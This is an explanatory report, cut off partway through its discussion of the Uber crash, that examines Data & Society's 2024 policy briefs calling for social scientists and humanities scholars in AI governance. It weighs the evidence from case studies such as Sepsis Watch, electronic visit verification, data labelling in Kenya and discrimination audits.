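# Data &amp; Society's policy briefs on sociotechnical expertise in AI governance

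## What are the briefs, and what led to them?

In May 2024 Data & Society, a nonprofit research institute in New York, published two linked policy briefs about how governments should deal with artificial intelligence (AI). In one, Brian J. Chen and Jacob Metcalf explain the "sociotechnical" approach, which means studying a technology and the people, institutions and power relations around it as one system. In the other, Serena Oduro and Tamara Kneese argue that governments need staff with training in the social sciences and humanities, because technical tests alone cannot show what will happen once people use an AI system. The institute's staff had been making parts of both arguments to US federal agencies since June 2023. When the briefs appeared, the federal government was recruiting hundreds of AI specialists and still deciding who qualified as one.

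### The institute and the authors

The researcher danah boyd, who spells the name without capitals, founded Data & Society in 2014, according to InfluenceWatch's *Data & Society* entry. boyd also works at Microsoft Research, according to EPIC's *danah boyd* profile. On its *About Us* page, Data & Society says it studies the social, political and economic implications of data-centric technologies, automation and AI, and uses that knowledge to shape policy. Most of its researchers trained in science and technology studies, a field that examines how social practices shape science and engineering, and vice versa.

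According to the institute's profiles, Brian J. Chen is a lawyer, Jacob Metcalf has a doctorate in philosophy, Serena Oduro has a degree in history and Tamara Kneese is a scholar of media and communication. None of the four profiles lists a computing degree. Chen came from the National Employment Law Project, where he worked on the rights of platform workers. When Data & Society (2023) announced his appointment as policy director that February, his duties included positioning sociotechnical research "as a tool for policy change". Metcalf ran the institute's AI on the Ground program, and Oduro was a senior policy analyst. Kneese, who had taught media studies and then worked at Intel, arrived in July 2023, when Data & Society (2023) put her in charge of its Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, a project to develop ways of evaluating how automated decisions affect people. The four recommend that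 governments use expertise close to their own, which is a reason to examine their evidence carefully but not to dismiss it.

### The documents of May 2024

Chen and Metcalf (2024) wrote *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a twelve-page explainer, for policymakers who keep seeing the word "sociotechnical" in official documents and may not know what it means. They think it may be "among the most misunderstood" terms in AI policy. They give the history of the idea, criticize loose use of the word, and offer three questions to ask of any AI system, each with a case study: what other systems surround the technology, what problem it can actually solve, and what inequalities of power are at work. They describe these questions as starting points, not a comprehensive toolkit.

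The explainer's last page is dated May 2024, and the newest works in its footnotes are from April of that year. The institute's website now serves it from a folder for 2026, which makes it look more recent.

The explainer refers readers to a two-page companion for specific policies. In that companion, *Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions*, Chen and Metcalf (2024) repeat the three questions and make three recommendations under each. One of the nine is that the "AI workforce" should include researchers from several disciplines who know how to study social dynamics empirically. Most of the others have little to do with who works for the government, and some would prohibit AI in whole sectors.

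*AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise* (Oduro and Kneese, 2024) is mainly about staffing. It was published on 15 May 2024 and has a more specific audience than the explainer. Oduro and Kneese recommend it to anyone, in the United States or abroad, who is developing AI safety tools, doing qualitative work on algorithmic impact assessments (documented studies of how a system is likely to affect people), writing standards for government purchasing of AI, or hiring for AI jobs. They say they do not mean to devalue technical work. Their recommendations on hiring, procurement and standards address the US federal government, but they consider them relevant to state, local and foreign governments too.

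The two pairs of authors worked closely together. Oduro commented on the explainer and Metcalf on the other brief. Chen then presented both briefs to legislators in *Why AI Policy Needs a Sociotechnical Perspective*, a Tech Policy Press article, and added that the approach calls for expertise beyond that of "hard-science technologists".

### The first requests, in the summer of 2023

The federal government had described AI as sociotechnical before Data & Society began asking it for sociotechnical experts. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and standards, published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, which Congress had ordered in a 2020 law. The framework is guidance for organizations that build or use AI, and both briefs quote its statement that AI systems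 are "inherently socio-technical in nature". NIST explained that risks and benefits can come from how people use a system, who operates it and the social context, as well as from the technology. Data & Society could therefore present its own premise as the government's. But the framework is voluntary, so it doesn't require agencies to hire sociotechnical experts.

Oduro, Metcalf and their colleague Ranjit Singh made the first of three requests on 12 June 2023. The addressee was the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, which was preparing a report on AI accountability and had put a list of questions to the public. Most of Data & Society's *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's Request for Comment* (2023) deals with audits, impact assessments and the public's access to them. Expertise comes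 up under question 31, about what the government should fund. The signatories proposed that research and standards agencies such as NIST and the National Science Foundation support work in three areas:

- methods for assessing the effects of automated decisions, including participatory ones, which give the people affected a part in the study;
- the social and economic value of audits and assessments;
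- other ways of making algorithmic systems accountable, and of giving affected groups a role in doing so.

They wrote that all of this required funding for sociotechnical methods and experts, and access to the AI systems. Without people who know about society, politics, the economy and culture, they argued, technical research would probably keep producing incomplete and discriminatory solutions. They made the request on behalf of researchers, most of whom would presumably have stayed outside the government, and none of it concerned federal jobs.

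That changed within a month, when Chen, Oduro and Sorelle Friedler, a senior policy fellow at the institute, wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 7 July 2023. The office was collecting views on national priorities for AI. Data & Society's *Response to the White House OSTP Request for Information on National Priorities* (2023) sets out a six-part plan for a national strategy. The fifth part, on knowledge, opens with the billion dollars that the government spent on redesigning science curricula during the space race of the 1960s, and proposes a similar investment in computer science teaching from elementary school upward. It then calls for sociotechnical expertise, "drawing from the humanities and other fields", at the core of the strategy, and for the government to strengthen that expertise "through federal funding and hiring". This last half-sentence contains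 the central demand of the Oduro and Kneese brief, which appeared ten months later.

In support, the signatories noted that the science office itself, NIST and the National AI Advisory Committee had all called for a sociotechnical approach. The committee, which advises the executive branch, was not wholly independent of Data & Society, whose executive director, Janet Haven, sat on it from 2022 to 2025, according to the University of Maryland's *Janet Haven, Data and Society* profile. Oduro and Kneese later took their definition of sociotechnical research from the committee's first annual report. The overlap does not discredit the definition, but it makes the agreement between the institute and the committee weaker evidence of a wide consensus.

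### The executive order and the hiring drive

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. The order gave federal agencies many tasks on AI and committed the administration to bringing AI professionals into government from many disciplines, including technology, policy, management, procurement, regulation, ethics, governance and law. The list was open-ended, but it did not mention the social sciences or the humanities, and the closest field it included was ethics.

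Some of the tasks fell to NIST, which asked the public for advice on them. One was to write a companion to the risk framework covering generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Oduro, Metcalf and Singh answered on 2 February 2024 with their colleagues Briana Vecchione and Meg Young. Data & Society's *Response to Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024) makes seven recommendations. The first is that NIST keep and expand the framework's sociotechnical focus. The third is that it draw on a "wide swath of professions, skills, and disciplinary expertise". The response lists developers, data scientists, security professionals, auditors and specialists in the field where a system will be used, as well as social scientists, economists, ethnographers, lawyers and labor advocates. The list includes no historians or philosophers, although the response recommends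 historical analysis as one of its research methods.

The argument was also more balanced here than in the earlier submissions. The signatories wrote that assessments that ignore human experience are not useful, but that relying on human experience alone makes it hard to identify the technical choices behind a bad result. They wanted people who understand human experience to work with people who understand the technology.

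By then NIST had a new body, the US AI Safety Institute, to develop ways of testing advanced AI. The House science committee wrote to NIST about the institute in December 2023, complaining that methods in AI safety were contested and lacked scientific validity. Data & Society's February response took up this complaint. If the methods were still unsettled, social scientists could hope to help shape them. Data & Society also made the wider case in Haven's written statement to the Senate in December and in a coalition letter in March, both listed in its *Policy Engagement* (2024).

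Oduro and Kneese then drew much of their material from two federal documents of March 2024. One was the accountability report on which NTIA had sought advice the previous summer. In it, NTIA recommended investment in federal personnel with "appropriate sociotechnical expertise" to carry out and review AI evaluations. In its comment, Data & Society had asked NTIA for research funding, whereas this recommendation was about staff. The two texts don't show whether the comment influenced the report.

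The other document was memo M-24-10, which set rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, issued it on 28 March. OMB created the post of Chief AI Officer, asked agencies to name a lead for AI hiring and encouraged them to recruit. It also required them to document the purpose and expected benefit of certain AI systems, with numbers where possible and qualitative analysis where not. This requirement created work for people who know how to conduct interview studies. Oduro and Kneese quote it in an endnote to the passage where they recommend their brief to people doing qualitative assessment.

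The executive order had launched the recruiting drive, called the National AI Talent Surge. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) reported on its progress on 26 April, less than three weeks before the briefs. Agencies had hired more than 150 people into AI and "AI-enabling" roles by the end of March. They planned to hire over 500 more through fiscal year 2025, not counting the Department of Defense, and said they would need about 350 beyond that.

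The task force's list of roles includes sociologists and economists, along with operations researchers, to analyze how AI models will affect society. But the hiring rules favored other fields. The government's personnel office had given agencies a "direct hire authority" for AI jobs, which let them skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates, and about 30 percent of the job announcements used it. The authority covered six occupations: information technology specialist, computer scientist, computer engineer, data scientist, operations researcher, and management and program analyst. A sociologist could perhaps have been hired as a program analyst, or through a separate route for temporary staff, but not as a sociologist. The task force's table of hires sorts them by hiring pathway, not by field, so it doesn't show how many were social scientists. When the task force explained why the government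 needed people to write AI policy, it cited a need for "technical expertise".

### What the briefs added

Much of the Oduro and Kneese brief comes directly from the response to NIST. Both texts explain, in nearly the same words, that generative AI is hard to assess because one model serves many uses. They also make a nearly identical claim that sociotechnical research can expose discrimination, improve design and help hold developers to account, and they cite the same three publications for it. Neither May brief reports new fieldwork.

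The institute's position on audits, though, had changed. In June 2023 Oduro, Singh and Metcalf told NTIA that audits "will always be a largely technical exercise", and assigned the social questions to impact assessments. By February 2024 the institute was telling NIST that the biggest difficulties in auditing often lay in the relations between auditors, vendors, customers and regulators, rather than in technical problems. In May Oduro and Kneese called it "imperative" to center humanities and social science expertise in both audits and assessments, claiming for their disciplines a job that the institute had left to engineers a year before. Part of the change is in what "audit" means, since they also use the word as social scientists do, for field studies that look for discrimination.

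The explainer gave an extended account of what "sociotechnical" means, which the submissions lacked. The NTIA comment and the letter to the White House each explain the term in a sentence or two, and the response to NIST lists methods. An official would have learned little from these submissions about what a sociotechnical expert does day to day, or how such a person differs from an ethicist.

Oduro and Kneese attached the general request to particular programs. In their recommendations they name the Talent Surge, the OMB memo and the US AI Safety Institute, none of which existed in July 2023. They describe their hiring recommendation as a mirror of NTIA's, but it goes further than NTIA's or anything in Data & Society's three submissions. They recommend that some of the job postings be for people whose expertise is purely in the humanities or social sciences, with no technical expertise required.

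## What does a "sociotechnical approach" mean, and do its examples support it?

Chen and Metcalf view technology and society as one system and think that neither can be understood without the other. They distinguish this view from the truism that each affects the other, which implies that the two are separate things that sometimes meet. To explain why an AI system succeeded or failed, they would look at what happens between the machine and the people around it, such as how staff respond to its alerts and whose work it interrupts.

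Chen and Metcalf don't want to replace technical analysis. Engineers still have to find out whether the code works, runs reliably in the laboratory and meets the customer's or regulator's specification. The sociotechnical questions matter most after deployment, when people outside the laboratory encounter the system. Chen and Metcalf acknowledge in a footnote that scholars of science and technology would dispute this division, since a laboratory is a social setting too. They accept the point but keep the division because it is useful for regulation.

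They think the most important consequence for policy is that developers, the organizations that deploy AI, and regulators would all become accountable for how machines "integrate with, reshape, and sometimes harm social systems". A developer could no longer hand over a working product and disclaim responsibility for what follows, and lawmakers could no longer see their role as protecting innovation from regulation.

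This claim goes further than the definition. Knowing that many people contributed to a bad result doesn't settle which of them should answer for it, and a developer might use the approach to spread the blame among its customers. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a developer who knows the results depend on how people use a system has less excuse for testing only the model.

### The coal mine

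The term "sociotechnical" is much older than the current debate about AI. In Chen and Metcalf's account, British sociologists who had worked for the military during the Second World War formed the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations. One of its earliest clients was the owner of a large coal mine who had brought in machinery that could cut enormous faces of coal. The machinery should have raised output per worker substantially, but the miners were unhappy and slowed down, which wiped out the gains. Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues (2025) also describe work stoppages and absenteeism in *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance*, and credit the term to Eric Trist and Fred Emery in particular.

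The Tavistock researchers observed and interviewed the miners. Under the old method, each small, stable team had mined its own tunnel and been paid by weight. A team could see at once how well it was doing, took pride in the result and competed with the others. The job was dangerous drudgery, but the miners had built their social life around it, even outside the mine. The new machines needed many workers at once. Management began to measure output in aggregate, and the skills and roles of the small teams lost their value. The researchers concluded that the owner could not restore productivity without treating the machinery and the miners' social structure as a single unit, which they called a "socio-technical system".

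Chen and Metcalf write that this analysis helped to repair some of the damage, but they give no output figures from before or after. Mehrotra and colleagues tell nearly the same story without citing a source, so their version adds little confirmation. The story is also awkward for a brief concerned with inequality, because it shows that a sociotechnical analysis can serve an employer as well as a workforce. The researchers were working for the mine's owner, and the problem they had to solve was lost output.

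Researchers in other fields then took up the term. Management scholars used it to fit software to a workplace's structure. The Dutch scholar Wiebe Bijker used it to explain why some early bicycle designs survived and others didn't. Part of his explanation was that some designers tried to limit women's new freedom to travel. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science policy, wrote of "sociotechnical imaginaries", the visions of a good technological future that nations pursue through policy. By the time the term reached AI policy, it was broad enough to cover both a team of miners and a state's ambitions.

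### What systems surround the technology?

Chen and Metcalf illustrate the first of their three questions with Sepsis Watch, a program at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina. Sepsis is a deadly complication of infection that doctors can treat but often struggle to diagnose early. The hospital introduced the program in its emergency department on 5 November 2018 (Sendak 2020, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*). A machine learning model calculates each patient's risk every hour. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team follows the results on a tablet from elsewhere in the building, reads the records of patients at high risk and phones the emergency physician. If the physician agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse checks that the staff complete a standard "bundle" of tests and treatments on time.

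The original study came from Data & Society. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) described the tool's development, drawing on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) followed its introduction into the hospital. It found that the tool disrupted working relationships, and that someone had to repair them before the tool could be useful. Nurses did most of this work. They had to tell physicians about patients the nurses had never seen, against the usual hierarchy, and do it tactfully enough that the physicians would listen.

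A separate set of interviews supports this account. Sandhu (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians between January and April 2019. The nurses had worked out their own methods, grouping several patients into one call, avoiding the end of a shift and mentioning details from the patient's record to show they had read it. Some physicians still found the calls disruptive. One complained that ordering a blood culture reliably set off a call an hour later, even though the order showed the physician was already thinking about infection. Nurses sometimes waited for more information before phoning, which used up part of the time gained by the early warning. Four of the fifteen interviewees had helped develop the program, which Sandhu warns may have made the findings more favorable.

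Chen and Metcalf overstate one part of the case. They write that the designers "had not considered" that nurses and technicians would do most of the work of handling the system. According to Sendak, the planners chose the rapid response nurses to receive the alerts because an earlier warning system had worn out frontline staff with alarms. Interface designers met the nurses repeatedly, and the first person to use the system on duty was a nurse who had helped to design it. In the four weeks before the launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week on relations between the nurses and the emergency staff. Duke seems not to have planned how the nurses would get physicians to listen, and the nurses largely worked that out for themselves.

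This correction doesn't weaken the general argument and may strengthen it. Duke staff spent about 8,000 hours on the project, much of it on matters that a test of the model would never have covered. But mainly clinicians, data scientists and managers chose the nurses and designed the routine, and the social scientists came in to evaluate it.

It is harder to establish whether patients benefited. Sendak reports that from March to August 2018, staff gave antibiotics and completed two key tests within three hours for 51 percent of 1,377 emergency patients with sepsis, and that 8.9 percent of the patients died in the hospital. Duke planned to compare these figures with results after the launch. The team had considered a randomized trial, but worried that the few trained nurses would affect the care of both groups. MedPath, a directory of clinical trials, lists the resulting study as completed,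 with 32,003 patients in a single group.

The later figures are encouraging but come with little explanation. In the annual report *Intrapreneurs 2025* (2025), the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the program, credits it with an 89 percent increase in bundle compliance since 2018 and a 27 percent fall in the ratio of observed to expected deaths. HIMSS, a health technology association, reports a 31 percent fall in Duke's sepsis mortality rate on a page promoting its assessment model for hospitals. Both organizations have an interest in the program's success, and neither summary includes a comparison group.

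Even if the improvement is real, we can't tell from these figures how much of it came from the nurses, because Duke replaced its earlier alerts with a better model and a new routine at the same time. According to Royer's (2020) summary of *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins wondered whether care had improved because the nurses' calls kept sepsis on physicians' minds, rather than because of the app's alerts. If so, the hospital might have achieved some of the benefit with the nurses' calls alone.

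Research on a different sepsis model, at the University of California, San Diego, gives some indirect evidence that the nurses matter. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compares two emergency departments before and after they introduced the model. In-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, and patients got antibiotics sooner in the roughly 55 percent of cases where nurses reported passing on the warning. But nurses may have passed on warnings more quickly for patients who were obviously ill, so this doesn't prove that the messages sped up treatment. A better test may be possible at Duke, where the newest version can send alerts by pager as well as through the web application. Comparing hospitals that put a nurse between the alert and the physician with hospitals that don't would separate the two explanations better than any of the figures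 so far.

### What problem can the technology actually solve?

The second question is aimed at technical fixes, which are attempts to solve a social problem only by adding or improving technology. Chen and Metcalf's example is electronic visit verification. In 2016 Congress required states to use it for home care paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The systems record when a care worker arrives and leaves, where the visit takes place and sometimes what the worker does (Iezzoni, 2020). Vendors promised less wasted time, and many federal policymakers wanted less fraud.

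Chen and Metcalf take their evidence from another Data & Society study, Mateescu's *Electronic Visit Verification* (2021), based on interviews around the country with twenty people who provided or received care, as well as with activists and advocates. Mateescu found that the monitoring eroded the support that older and disabled people relied on, and placed unacknowledged burdens on them and their workers. Much of an aide's work doesn't divide neatly into tasks that an app can log. The software also seemed designed for programs with a central manager, so it was a poor fit for "self-directed" programs, in which the person receiving care directs the worker. Mateescu's *Working against the Clock* (2024), also based on interviews, described how location tracking recorded service recipients' own lives in detail and restricted their movements.

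These interviews are good evidence that the system harmed some of the people it was supposed to help, and of how it did so, but they are weaker evidence for Chen and Metcalf's broader claim that an app intended to improve care "has had the opposite effect". Testing that claim about the whole program would take figures on missed visits, hours of care, staff turnover and fraud from before and after the mandate. Chen and Metcalf cite only the law and Mateescu's study. Fraud could have fallen while many workers and patients suffered, in which case the policy would have had a benefit to weigh against the harm.

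Other work on the subject doesn't fill this gap. Iezzoni also interviewed paid care workers and 21 disabled people receiving care about visit verification, but submitted the article in June 2019, before the January 2020 deadline for personal care, so it is better evidence of what people feared or expected than of the nationwide mandate's effects. Marketplace's *An app to track home health care aides has unintended effects* reports that the app in Arkansas was glitchy. Its source is the writer Virginia Eubanks, who had covered the story with Mateescu, so it isn't fully independent either. Miller, Breslin and Chapman (2021), in *Impact of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) on Personal Care Services Workers*, describe a system that each state implements, by telephone and computer. Researchers could therefore get better evidence by comparing states that track workers closely with those that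 require less tracking.

Chen and Metcalf think a sociotechnical approach would at least have considered the aides' existing routines and their likely reaction, and might have asked Medicaid beneficiaries what they needed. That seems sensible, but Congress had already told states to make the system "minimally burdensome", so lawmakers knew it could be a burden. Chen and Metcalf blame the lack of federal guidance for what followed. Better research might have led to better guidance, or officials might have read the research and still decided that catching fraud mattered more.

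### What power inequalities are at play?

For the third question, Chen and Metcalf turn from the users of AI to the people who help build it. To stop its language model GPT-3 from producing toxic text, OpenAI needed a tool that could recognize such text, and the tool had to learn from examples labelled by people. OpenAI hired an outsourcing firm in Kenya, whose poorly paid workers read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and racist hatred. Some of the material was illegal under US law. Reducing users' exposure to such material therefore increased the workers' exposure to it.

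For this example, Chen and Metcalf cite a Wall Street Journal article from July 2023. They don't say how many workers the newspaper interviewed or how it chose them, so the case can't support an estimate of how many labellers were harmed. It does support the narrower point that an engineer who measured only the model's output would have recorded an improvement and missed the harm to the workers who labelled the training data.

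Chen and Metcalf add that cleaning up datasets has "arguably" made technology firms more dependent on underpaid contract labor. They are right to hedge, because one contract cannot establish this trend. The sociotechnical approach also contributes least to this example, because a labor inspector could have found the same harm by looking at wages and working conditions. The approach adds a link to a technical decision, since the choice to build that kind of filter created the job. Chen and Metcalf themselves propose traditional remedies, such as union organizing and enforcement of labor law, alongside data governance.

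### How far do the cases reach?

All three cases show that a technical test can miss something important, so an accurate model isn't automatically safe or useful. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because Chen and Metcalf chose them to illustrate an argument and knew how each had turned out. An AI system that staff adopted without trouble, or one that failed simply because the model was bad, would have illustrated the argument poorly, and the explainer includes neither.

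Comparing Duke with visit verification doesn't establish that a sociotechnical process prevents failure, because the two cases differ in almost every other way. Duke involved its nurses early and reports good results, while the policymakers behind visit verification understood the work badly and people suffered. But Duke was also building a tool for its own skilled staff, and could change it within weeks when they complained. Congress imposed visit verification on every state and on a low-wage workforce, partly because it suspected some of the workers were cheating. Consultation might explain the difference in results, but so might money, trust or the purpose of the technology.

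Better evidence would come from comparing similar agencies that introduce similar systems, some with early fieldwork among the people affected and some without. The cases suggest that such a study should count the calls and workarounds that staff invent, and include the people who label the data as well as those who use the product. The nine recommendations that Chen and Metcalf attach to their questions rest on this kind of plausible mechanism, not on a measured effect of earlier policies.

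### Is the word too vague?

Another objection is that "sociotechnical" means too little to guide policy. Chen and Metcalf supply much of the evidence for this themselves. The White House used the idea in its 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* without defining the term. Others define it as the interaction between technology and society, which Chen and Metcalf call accurate but banal. Research teams at AI companies apply the term to some of their own work. Some technologists use it more cynically, as a label for social problems they would rather leave to someone else, which is nearly the opposite of its original meaning. The confusion has also made the term an easy target for people who see any concern about discrimination as an obstacle to innovation.

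They reply that "sociotechnical" refers to "an empirical method to observe how technologies operate in a broader context". They write that it isn't a synonym for "messy" or a placeholder for "ethical", "good" or "woke". This answer is useful because people can check empirical claims. For example, a researcher can go to the hospital to test the claim that nurses made Sepsis Watch work.

The explainer contains little method. An official can use its three questions to decide where to look, but not to decide how many people to interview, where the surrounding system ends, or what finding would count against the analysis. The third question also assumes that inequalities of power exist. The procedures are in the underlying studies. Sandhu, for instance, asked everyone in each group the same questions, coded the transcripts in three stages, and stopped when new interviews produced no new themes.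 Those are ordinary social science methods, and a researcher could use them without calling the result sociotechnical.

Academic use of "sociotechnical" has not become much more consistent since the explainer appeared. Mehrotra and colleagues argue that interpretations of "sociotechnical AI" have fragmented and that the term is now "ubiquitous and hollow". They searched three academic databases in October 2024 and got 1,525 results, which they were still screening when they published their first impressions. They describe three ways of using the term. Some authors use it instrumentally, to make a technical product look responsible or to satisfy a regulator. Others try to put it into practice, for example through participatory design or audits of a system in its actual setting. A third group uses it to criticize the economic and political interests behind AI.

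Mehrotra and colleagues don't report how many papers fall into each group, so their review can't yet show that most uses are hollow. They cite the explainer, and their complaint resembles Chen and Metcalf's own. Their remedy may not help much, because they want a sociotechnical account to cover power, empirical research, affected communities, infrastructure and human-computer interaction, a longer list than Chen and Metcalf's. They presented the paper in April 2025 at a workshop organized to draft a research agenda. Feng, Pang and colleagues wrote in the workshop proposal, *Sociotechnical AI Governance*, that despite growing calls for sociotechnical methods, concrete agendas "have yet to emerge".

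The vagueness matters more in law than in research, because a researcher can make a loose idea precise when designing a study, while a law needs wording that a company can follow and a court can interpret. During negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, Chen and Metcalf report, two committees of the European Parliament proposed that AI standards take "sociotechnical aspects" into account. The proposal failed, and the final text refers to "technical standards". Chen and Metcalf present this as lawmakers pushing social factors aside. They may be right, but a company trying to comply would have had good reason to ask what the phrase required. Officials can require specific practices without using the word "sociotechnical", for instance by requiring an agency to observe a system in use and interview the people who work with it before extending it to more offices.

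## Why would governments need social scientists and humanities scholars?

An agency that wants to observe an AI system in use and interview the people who work with it needs someone who knows how to do that well. Oduro and Kneese argue that people with this skill usually come from the social sciences and humanities, and that a government that ignores them may end up with systems that "technically perform as intended" but fail in the real world. They see three kinds of work for such people: assessing generative AI, auditing AI systems and studying their impacts, and involving the public in decisions. Their evidence is strongest for audits and weakest for public participation. Nearly all of it concerns social science, so the case for hiring historians or philosophers is weaker.

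### Assessing a system with no fixed use

If a model only reads X-rays, an assessor can list the patients and staff it will affect, but a general-purpose chatbot might be used to write code in one office and summarize benefit claims in another. Oduro and Kneese conclude that technical methods alone can't assess such a model comprehensively, because it isn't tied to a predefined set of uses and users. They are right, but an ethnographer can't visit every office either. Fieldwork is more useful for finding problems that nobody thought to test for, which a technical team can then look for on a larger scale.

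Their example is a small study of whether generative AI helps disabled people. *An Autoethnographic Case Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence's Utility for Accessibility* (Glazko, Yamagami et al., 2023) used autoethnography, a method in which researchers record and analyze their own experience. From March to early June 2023, the seven researchers, some of them disabled, used tools such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney for their own needs. Each wrote down what they had wanted, what worked, and whether the result showed ableism (prejudice against disabled people). They met weekly, and at the end a second team member sorted each person's notes into themes. To protect their anonymity, they published vignettes that often combined several people's experiences.

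The results were mixed. In one vignette, a researcher with brain fog asks a tool to summarize a paper, and the tool turns its nuanced argument into advice to consult caregivers in place of chronically ill people. Only someone who knew the paper would notice the error. In another, an autistic researcher has GPT-4 rewrite some workplace messages. The readability scores improve, but trusted colleagues often prefer the originals and call the new versions "robotic". The researcher still prefers the new versions because using the tool makes them feel more confident. A test that measured only readability would not have captured this disagreement.

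Glazko and colleagues found the tools least useful when people needed the same help to check the output that they had wanted from the tool. A blind developer, for example, could generate the code for a chart but couldn't see that the chart made no sense. That is a valuable hypothesis, but seven accessibility researchers can't show how common the problem is, and the tools they used are now several generations old. Oduro and Kneese write that the study was used to "determine the technology's accessibility", but it couldn't determine that, and Glazko and colleagues themselves called for more systematic evaluations. Most of them also worked in a school of computer science and engineering, so the study is good evidence for the method but weaker evidence for hiring people with no technical training.

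Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposed a way to combine technical tests with this kind of research. They worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and divided safety evaluation into three layers, which they illustrated with misinformation:

| Layer | What evaluators study | What they might ask about misinformation |
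|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model and its parts, including its outputs and training data | How often does the model produce false statements? |
| Human interaction | People using the system | Do users believe the false statements, and do labels on AI content help? |
| Systemic impact | Society, the economy and the natural environment | Do people lose trust in shared media once the system is in wide use? |

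Evaluators can work on all three layers at once. Weidinger and colleagues call capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient", because the same false answer may be harmless to an expert and dangerous to a patient. They also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most were at the capability layer, and evaluations at the other two were rare. They didn't search the literature systematically, so they may have missed fieldwork by people who don't call their studies "evaluations". The framework was still in use in 2025, when *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, a paper on disagreement among the people who label data, set out the same three layers.

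The two outer layers need several kinds of specialist. Psychologists can run experiments on whether users trust a system too much, and economists can study its effects on jobs. Weidinger and colleagues also cite the ethnography of Sepsis Watch at Duke as an example of studying the impact on a single local system. This is a good argument for hiring social scientists, but it doesn't establish which kinds an agency should hire first.

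### Auditing and impact assessment

Oduro and Kneese's best evidence is about housing. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large audits of discrimination, which community groups and local researchers carried out. Real people went through home searches so that researchers could compare how sellers and landlords treated Black and white applicants. According to *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021), the audits showed widespread discrimination against Black tenants and homebuyers and influenced federal policy.

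An audit of this kind is a field experiment. The researcher matches the testers on everything except the characteristic under study, such as race, and measures the difference in treatment. This makes it stronger evidence than the interviews behind most of the two briefs' other examples. But testers may still differ in ways the researcher can't see, and an audit captures only one moment in a longer process. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 hiring audits, most of which stopped at the invitation to interview. Only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, and together these showed substantial further discrimination after the invitation.

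Audits of AI can stop too early in the same way. In a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amazon's face recognition product wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80 percent instead of the 99 percent that the company recommended for public safety. The ACLU argued that the default was closer to how customers would use the product. Testing the software at both settings is a technical job, but someone also has to find out which setting police departments use.

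Oduro and Kneese also value the housing audits because communities took part in them. Full participation may not be compatible with full rigor, however. Vecchione and colleagues report that partnerships between researchers and communities became less common partly because they took a lot of resources and brought academics little reward, while expectations of statistical rigor rose. Many researchers began sending out fictitious applications instead, which a small team can do on a large scale without involving a community. An agency would have to decide how much control over a study to give up for participation.

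Oduro and Kneese present crowdsourced audits as a modern equivalent, in which users donate their data and researchers look for discrimination in it. Their endnote cites only a different kind of exercise, a 2021 contest in which Twitter paid outsiders to find bias in its image-cropping algorithm. Vecchione and colleagues describe a closer match, the news organization The Markup's Citizen Browser project, in which panel members installed a browser that recorded data about their Facebook and YouTube accounts. The data show what real people see, but researchers can't vary one characteristic at a time as they can in a housing audit, so it is harder to establish what caused a difference. Oduro and Kneese write that such methods provide "more robust findings", but they don't report any.

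### Public participation

The third part of the argument is that people affected by a system should have influence over it, "including decision-making power", and that social scientists know how to organize this. Oduro and Kneese list repeated user testing, surveys and focus groups, methods they trace to anthropology and sociology. They don't describe a case in which these methods changed an AI system or a government's decision to use one.

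The methods on their list also fall short of the goal. An agency can run an excellent focus group and then ignore the findings. Whether tenants can veto a screening algorithm depends on the law and on who controls the budget, and a staff sociologist may have no say over either. Social scientists could still improve consultation, for example by noticing who hasn't turned up. Oduro and Kneese have shown that social scientists have relevant skills, but not that hiring them would give the public more power.

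### What caused the two car crashes?

Oduro and Kneese use two fatal crashes involving automated cars to show that safety takes more than good engineering. They write that both vehicles had appropriate technical safety measures, and that the crashes happened because human operators used them rarely or hesitantly. Their source is Raji and Dobbe's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which relied on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such crashes. The NTSB's reports contradict the claim that the safety measures were appropriate.

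In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. Its system was designed not to brake in an emergency if braking could soften the crash but not prevent it. Uber relied on the operator to step in, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. The company had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked what the remaining one was doing.

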